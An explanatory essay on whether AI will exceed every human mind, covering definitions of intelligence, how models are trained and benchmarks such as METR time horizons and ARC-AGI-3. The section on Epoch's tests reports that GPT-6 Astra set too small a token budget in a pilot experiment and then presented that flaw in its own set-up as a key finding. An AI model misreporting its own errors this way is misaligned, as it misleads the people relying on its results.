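# Whether AI will become more capable than any human mind, and what greater capability consists of

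## The claim and where AI stands

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a contract, proving a theorem or planning an experiment. Many researchers and AI companies expect some AI system to be more capable than any human within about ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the premise that there is "a serious chance" that AI far smarter than humans will exist within the decade.

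Capability here means how reliably a system reaches goals across many situations, including new ones. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not satisfy the claim because it can only play chess, and neither would an encyclopedia, however much information it contains. A single system would be enough, even if it were expensive, not for sale or little used, and had not yet changed the economy. It would have to be more capable than every individual person, not just the average one.

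The claim concerns a level of capability between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI at roughly the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, though authors differ on which humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) measured it against the best human brains in a short essay, *Superintelligence*. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) measure it against large groups of experts working together in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. A system that outperformed every individual scientist, lawyer and engineer but not a well-run research institute would be past AGI and would make the ten-year claim true, but it would not be a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' definition.

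### Possibility, kind and date

The claim combines three questions: whether a machine more capable than any human is possible, whether its advantage would be a difference in kind, and when such a machine will exist. A difference in kind is an advantage that the weaker mind could not match with more time, more copies of itself or more facts.

Each question needs its own evidence. Arguments about whether AI can surpass every human mind depend on physics, the theory of computation and how close the best human performance is to the best possible performance, but they don't establish when it will happen. Finding out what greater capability consists of requires comparing minds, for example by testing whether the gap closes when the weaker player gets a month for every move or a thousand colleagues. Estimates of the date depend on how fast computing power and measured performance have grown, and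 on what informed forecasters expect.

A person can be confident that AI will surpass human minds but unsure when or by what methods. In 2009 Bostrom thought that machines might one day vastly outperform the best human brains, and that better architectures and learning algorithms, which he called "qualitative" advantages, might matter more than extra speed and memory. He also wrote that such machines did not seem imminent, and that nobody was in a position to know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades or centuries. Seventeen years later, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, but they allow that progress with present methods may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

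Many arguments about AI surpassing human minds confuse whether it is possible with when it might happen. A shortage of electricity or training data is a reason to expect it later, but not to think it impossible. An argument that nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level is no reason to expect it in 2036 rather than 2136.

### From speculation to company aim

The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 talk that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, forecast in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised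 if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom made a case in 1998 for superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, but was more reserved in the 2009 essay. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, brought the subject, and especially its dangers, to a wide public.

For most of this time, the idea had little to do with what companies planned to build. Genewein and colleagues date the change to the last decade, when human-level AI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete ten-year target for many of the largest AI organisations. Such a target is weak evidence that a company will reach it, and firms raising money have reason to sound confident. But the target does bring resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the decade.

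### How developers make and run a model

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to one another. The model's weights are numbers that record the strength of each connection. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of an image model. Its early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and its deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects, without anyone specifying the features by hand.

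Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. For text, the procedure splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeated across a very large body of text, this process favours weights that capture whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, facts, the steps of an argument and the logic of a computer program. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

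The resulting base model has broad information but no particular aim. Developers then refine it, mainly by reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward instead of by imitation. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human raters, and sometimes a program computes it by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Automatic checking takes few resources and is hard to dispute, and it exists for mathematics and programming far more than for, say, graphic design. That probably explains part of the unevenness in what models can do. Because the reward depends on the result and not on resemblance to a human example, a model may arrive at methods no person has used.

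Computing power matters when people use a model as well as when it is trained. Until recently, most gains came from larger training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements had come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. "Reasoning" models use this extra computation to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then invented a justification for each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Longer reasoning costs more, since companies charge by the token, and it does not always help, because chains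 of thought can wander or repeat themselves.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools. Developers build one by wrapping a model in software that lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest model, describes engineering runs that last for days, in which the model directs hundreds of other agents and sometimes more than a thousand.

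### How researchers measure models

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Many resemble exams with an answer key, and these stop being useful for comparison once systems score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which leaves almost no room for the next model to score higher.

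One alternative is to grade tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with more than a hundred software tasks in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses an agent's successes and failures to calculate the agent's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the agent completes half the time. The agent itself may take more or less time. Estimates are less precise for the longest horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test contained few very long tasks and the model could already complete nearly all of the tasks in it.

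Other tests use real work. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's jobs and marked the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives the reasons for testing this way. Ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, their makers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems instead of people, and developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch found failures that an answer key would hardly catch. Asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under study too small a token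 budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this flaw in its own set-up as a key finding about the models.

### AI in December 2026

The newest leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared them in late November. Models of this class often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest measurements, puts the length at about a working week. They have also solved famous open problems. Genewein and colleagues list a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two problems in the physics of black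 holes. The models do a growing share of AI research too. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for most of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, however, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On open-ended work the results are uneven. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, which still falls below a professional's standard on more than half of them. At Epoch, the two leading models of October met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average, but Hong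 and colleagues note that any of that work would have been rejected or sent back if a human had handed it in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because its abilities lie far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. Which tasks fall in each group keeps changing. Epoch's staff dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and they now leave part of that job to it.

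## Stored knowledge and the capability to reach goals

Capability includes more than stored knowledge, which is the facts and ready-made procedures a system has before it meets a task. It also includes handling situations for which the system has nothing ready. Language models already hold more facts than any person, so if capability were only stored knowledge, the ten-year claim would have come true some years ago. Few people think it did.

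Philosophers and psychologists drew similar distinctions about people in the 1940s. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A person can memorize every maxim of chess strategy and still play badly. Ryle argued that more maxims would not help, because if acting intelligently always required consulting the right maxim first, choosing that maxim intelligently would require another, and so on without end. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how to do something is still knowledge of a fact. In their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one, though even if they are right, nobody learns that fact by reading it.

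The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new and complex problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up over time. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the example of an adolescent, who may match an adult in fluid intelligence but has had fewer years to build up crystallized intelligence. They add that it is difficult to tell how much each influences the other.

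Cattell and Ryle draw different distinctions. Ryle classes touch-typing as know-how, while Cattell groups it with vocabulary and dates because the typist learned it earlier. Cattell's distinction is more useful for machines, since a program can store a procedure as easily as a fact. A pocket calculator, for example, has plenty of know-how but cannot deal with anything new.

### Reward across every environment

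Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a definition that would apply to any system at all. They compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and drew out what most had in common: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is almost exactly what capability means in the ten-year claim. They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

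The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, such as chess, a maze or a job. The reward is a number that measures how well things are going, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment dominates the sum. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about a millionth. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

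There are infinitely many such environments, so the weights cannot all be equal. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because a good learner prefers simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58. An agent that habitually made guesses like 58 would do badly in most simple environments and get a low score.

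The formula ranks some systems in a sensible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a high reward in chess, an environment of small weight, and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would outrank Deep Blue, because nearly every environment has some regularity that the learner can find this way. An agent that also looks two steps ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little on every turn, while climbing earns nothing on that turn but sixteen times the resting reward on the next, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom.

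In this account, stored knowledge matters only for the reward it brings. Legg and Hutter consider whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that the answer depends on how much time the task allows. Solving a hard problem immediately takes experience, while solving it eventually may require only trying every possibility. They place intelligence between these two, as the ability to learn as quickly as the problem permits.

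Nobody can compute the score, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside and proposes a workable substitute. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so a shift of 20 bits can change it about a millionfold.

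The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses, and the top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. No one knows the human score. Legg and Hutter suspected that it might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, therefore take from the score the idea that intelligence is a continuum, rather than using it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the range to tasks of present and future human interest.

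### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, another AI researcher, thinks that a score for performance measures the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a developer can "buy" skill at almost any known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. His example is a program that stores past situations, each with a good response, and answers a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, although its ability to handle the unfamiliar would never improve. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency at acquiring skills. In simplified form:

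intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the task-relevant information a system has at the start. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives while practising. Repeating what a learner has already absorbed adds nothing to its experience. If a fast learner has what it needs after ten rounds of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten rounds of experience for the first and a hundred for the second. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, one with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, the other with priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.6. The first scores three times as high because it needed a third of the information.

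Generalization difficulty is the extent to which the test requires something other than the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, each labelled true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the shortest rule that fits is "true if positive". That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Storing past cases helps with a new case here, even though a shorter rule was enough for training.

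Chollet's account comes closest to separating knowledge from capability, because it measures how efficiently a system learns and counts the knowledge it already has against its score. But it leaves out how much the system can already do. A surgeon who has become slow to learn would score below a quick first-year student, but a patient who needs an operation should choose the surgeon. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and does not claim it is the only correct one.

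Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds. In his view, human intelligence resembles physical fitness in that it is general across the things people do but useless for most conceivable tasks. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map almost at a glance, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Any comparison of minds must therefore specify a range of tasks, and Chollet chooses the human range. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the home page of the benchmarks that grew out of his paper, accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. In 2019 Chollet judged that the neural networks of the day were little better than his nearest-match program, but later scores on those benchmarks have made that judgment out of date.

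### How small a target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, proposed a measure based only on an agent's results, not on its learning. He ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. This fraction is the chance that a random choice would have done at least as well. The base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal is the agent's optimization power in bits.

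Suppose a delivery driver has 1,024 possible routes and prefers faster ones. If she takes the fastest, the fraction of routes at least as fast is 1/1,024, and because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, she has exerted 10 bits. If she takes the sixty-fourth fastest, the fraction is 64/1,024, or 1/16, which makes 4 bits. The slowest route is worth 0 bits, since any random choice would do at least as well. Each additional bit halves this fraction, so an outcome that chance would produce once in a million tries is worth about 20 bits.

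The count does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that the second-best of three outcomes scores the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Numerical values for the outcomes would capture this difference, but they have no natural zero. The post finds that if values are measured from the worst outcome, adding an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening can push the score as low as one likes.

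The choice of starting odds also matters. A commenter on the same post imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the outcomes differ enormously in bits. Starting odds that reflect the surroundings would help, since a taco is more likely in Berkeley than in a desert, but working out those odds is most of the problem of determining which tasks are hard.

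Readers of Yudkowsky's original post objected that wealth and power also bring people unlikely outcomes, and that the measure does not include the number of attempts. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain, and his post ends by defining it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Both adjectives help distinguish knowledge from capability. A driver who memorised the fastest route last year scores the same 10 bits as one who works it out this morning. Their results differ only when a bridge closes or when they have to use a map to find a route in another city.

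### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes intelligence by the work it does and compares it to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn energy into motion. The work of intelligence consists of prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome).

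Predictions can be scored objectively, but the most obvious rule, rewarding a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, teaches her to exaggerate. If she believes rain has an 80 percent chance, announcing 100 percent gives her an average reward of 0.8, while honestly announcing 80 percent for rain and 20 percent for dry weather gives her only 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which omits the reward on dry days.)

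Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive. With logarithms to base 2, the honest forecast averages −0.72, where closer to zero is better. Announcing 99 percent averages −1.34, announcing 60 percent averages −0.85, and being certain of something false scores negative infinity. Other scoring rules also encourage honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it gives the same total whether "blue sky and dry ground" is treated as one question or two. Developers use this score in pretraining.

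Steering cannot be scored the way prediction can, because people may steer toward different goals. Two excellent generals may be trying to defeat each other, whereas excellent forecasters with the same information will come to agree about tomorrow's weather. To judge how well someone steers, an observer has to know what that person wants to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares's account therefore does not give a single number for capability. It also does not require breadth, since they count the chess program Stockfish as steering and the stock market as predicting, each in a narrow domain.

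Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that the book's definition of intelligence combines two separate capacities, understanding and acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but not clear it. The reviewer says that language models predict but do not steer, and argues that the parts of an agent that set goals and plan are conventional software. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that very good prediction requires steering, since a physicist has to design experiments, notice that the apparatus needs stronger magnets and change the plan. The reviewer answers that a weather model able to run experiments would forecast better but still not control the weather.

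Reason is right that accurate prediction alone does not bring about any outcome, which is a good argument for measuring prediction separately from steering, the ability to bring outcomes about. Its description of language models no longer fits, since in current agents the model itself chooses the actions. Developers first train a model to predict, then use reinforcement learning to train steering directly.

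### An encyclopedia, a novice and a lookup table

An encyclopedia holds a great deal of knowledge but has no capability by any of the four accounts, because it takes no actions, learns no skills and pursues no goals. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent, and answer that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it effectively. A printed tide table is a slightly harder case because it would score well on prediction. But the people who compiled it did all the predicting, and the table would become useless if dredging the harbour changed the tides.

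A more realistic case is a novice with no medical training who has a complete medical library and a patient with a fever. The library may contain every fact a doctor would use, but the novice does not know which symptoms matter, which book to open, or when to stop reading and act. The novice will probably fail if given only an afternoon, but may become a doctor if given ten years. By Legg and Hutter's measure, the library adds whatever extra reward the novice can get from it in the time available. Chollet would look at how much the novice has to read before the treatment works. A language model with a search tool is in a similar position, except that it reads much faster, and its remaining failures are more likely to come from choosing badly what to look for or how to use what it finds.

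The hardest case is a machine that seems very capable but only looks up stored replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and store the list in a simple machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour on any subject. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand.

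Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he can play chess. One objection is that every machine merely displays its makers' intelligence. Block replies that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would be different, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

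Another objection is that the machine could not exist. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. There are then 10^1500 possible conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that he is disputing a claim about what intelligence means, so the machine need only be logically possible. A critic who adds that real intelligence must avoid such an explosion of possibilities has accepted Block's conclusion, because the definition then depends on what happens inside the machine.

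The four accounts differ on this machine. It scores zero on Chollet's measure, because a system that starts with the whole solution faces no generalization difficulty. Legg and Hutter discuss Block's argument and accept that a gigantic table would score high if it really did succeed across a wide range of environments, and they do not care how it works. Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, would also give the table the same score as a thinker who gave equally good answers.

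Legg and Hutter's answer is the right one for the question of whether AI will surpass every human, because that claim is about which goals a system reaches. But Block's arithmetic also makes his machine much less of a worry in practice. If an hour's conversation could go in more ways than there are particles in the universe, then nothing that exists handles open-ended situations by retrieval alone. A model that handles enough unfamiliar cases must be computing many of its answers. Success on a fixed benchmark of a few hundred questions does not support that inference, because a table of the answers would easily fit on a phone.

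### Expertise and the power of knowledge

Some of the best evidence about human experts suggests that much of their ability is stored knowledge. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real chess games for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild them from memory. The master placed about sixteen of the roughly two dozen pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Masters apparently see familiar groups of pieces where beginners see single ones, and Simon estimated that masters know tens of thousands of such groups. Later experiments found that masters have a small advantage on random boards too, as one would expect if a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

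These results are strong evidence against the view that expertise is pure reasoning, but they don't show that a chess master only looks up stored answers. Most middle-game positions are new, so the master has to combine stored patterns and calculate from them. The master also had to learn those patterns. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it. Stored knowledge can explain much of a person's lead in one field, but not their ability to acquire similar knowledge in another.

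In the 1980s, the American AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that programs perform well mainly because of the specific knowledge they contain, and that better reasoning methods matter much less. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense statements by hand, eventually millions of them. The system never gained the broad competence he expected. Lenat and Feigenbaum had themselves written that an agent in an unexpected situation must fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant cases. Adding more statements does not supply the ability to choose a useful analogy, much as Ryle's argument would predict.

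Language models partly support Lenat's view, since broad ability appeared only after developers trained them on an enormous range of text. But pretraining also produced procedures for using the facts, whereas Cyc's staff had to write such procedures separately. Longer reasoning at the time of use adds no facts to the weights, so when it corrects a wrong answer, the improvement must come from better use of what the model already held.

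### How far the two come apart

Capability requires some knowledge, although knowledge can exist without capability, as in an encyclopedia. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. A method that learns well in this world must therefore contain assumptions that suit this world, such as that objects persist when out of sight. Chollet holds that people are born with such assumptions and that their quick learning depends on them. He tries to separate knowledge about the world, which a fair test should hold equal across test-takers, from knowledge about how to learn, which he regards as part of intelligence. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective. The brain's machinery for navigation, for example, could count as either.

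The distinction between stored knowledge and capability is even less clear when the knowledge is a procedure. A child who has memorised a table of sums can answer only those sums, while a child who has memorised the method of long addition can add numbers that nobody has ever written down. Both rely on memory, but what they memorised differs in how far it applies beyond the cases they learned it from, which is a matter of degree. A system with enough widely applicable procedures, and some skill in combining them, would be highly capable even if every procedure had been stored in advance.

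Comparing two systems with equal knowledge is therefore more practical than trying to remove knowledge from one of them. Genewein and colleagues apply this rule to AIXI, a learning method that has not yet studied anything. They note that comparing it with a trained language model would be unfair unless AIXI had received the same training data. Comparing people with models raises a similar difficulty, because a model has read far more than any person and outsiders rarely know exactly what. A fair test therefore needs tasks on which neither side gains an advantage from what it has already learned.

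## Tests that separate what AI knows from what it can learn and do

One way to find out whether AI's recent gains are in knowledge or in capability is to score the two separately. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, does this using a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides that person's abilities into ten, following a theory that later psychologists built on Cattell's work, and gives each up to 10 points. The ten include general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to Cattell's fluid intelligence.

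GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 points out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Knowledge accounted for only one of the 30 extra points, rising from 8 out of 10 to 9. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10, while the ability to store new long-term memories stayed at 0.

The scale exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It stops at what an educated adult knows, so learning more specialist facts would not raise a model's score. The total is also hard to interpret, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory might be useless for a job that takes months. The rise in reasoning is the more informative result, provided the models had not practised on similar puzzles.

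### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 new video games, to make such practice useless. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on it, describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares that the player changes by pressing a few keys or clicking a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by acting and seeing what changes. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so the games rely only on knowledge that every person has, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

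The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones, because it believes that training on similar puzzles spoiled its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those benchmarks use still puzzles, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. While working on one of the benchmark puzzles, Gemini 3 named the colour that each number stands for in the public version, although its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

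An AI system can score much higher on the still puzzles than on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October 2026 at 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### Counting moves

To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play games they had never seen at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.

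A model's score for a level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to the model's number of moves. The score counts only moves, not the thinking between them, so it reflects how much experience of the game the model needed. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 moves each. A model completes the first two levels in 10 moves each and the next two in 20 each, then fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. After weighting, they add up to 4.75 out of 15, so the model scores 32 percent despite completing four of the five levels.

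In the forum post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 writes that this metric looks designed to keep machines' scores low. The squaring and the weights penalize anything below the human baseline so heavily that the score is close to a yes-or-no answer. They also dispute the claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games, and guess that an average person would score between 40 and 80 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* partly supports this. On the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. "Solvable by humans" means that each game was solved by at least one person, and the baseline for a late level comes only from the people who completed it.

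The objection matters less for the low scores at launch. ARC Prize stops a model at about five times the human number of moves, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4 percent. Models that scored below 1 percent were failing to finish most levels.

ARC Prize changed the scoring after launch. The baseline had been the second-best player's action count, and on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make that count impossible to match. ARC Prize replaced it with the median player's count, and also let models earn up to 115 percent on a level to offset weaker scores on others. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

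### From below 1 percent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games from these two later models, which did no better. The models often identified that a key rotated an object but didn't work out what the rotation was for. Their stored knowledge also misled them, because they mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves testing the rules of those games. When Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game by luck, it carried its wrong theory into the second level and never recovered.

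By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on its harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the notes a model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness preserves the reasoning and summarises older material when it grows too long.

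OpenAI had pressed for that second arrangement in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's new score as 38.3 percent, probably on the public games. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had existing models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game, and reported 99 percent on the public games without changing the models.

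Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than at maximum effort with the standard one. The harness clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sol had the same two settings and got 38.3 percent, apparently on easier games. Astra also did on its own some of what Zeng and colleagues' harness had made earlier models do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves. The human players could remember their earlier thoughts too, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

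With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 100 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scores 70.3 percent with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2 percent.

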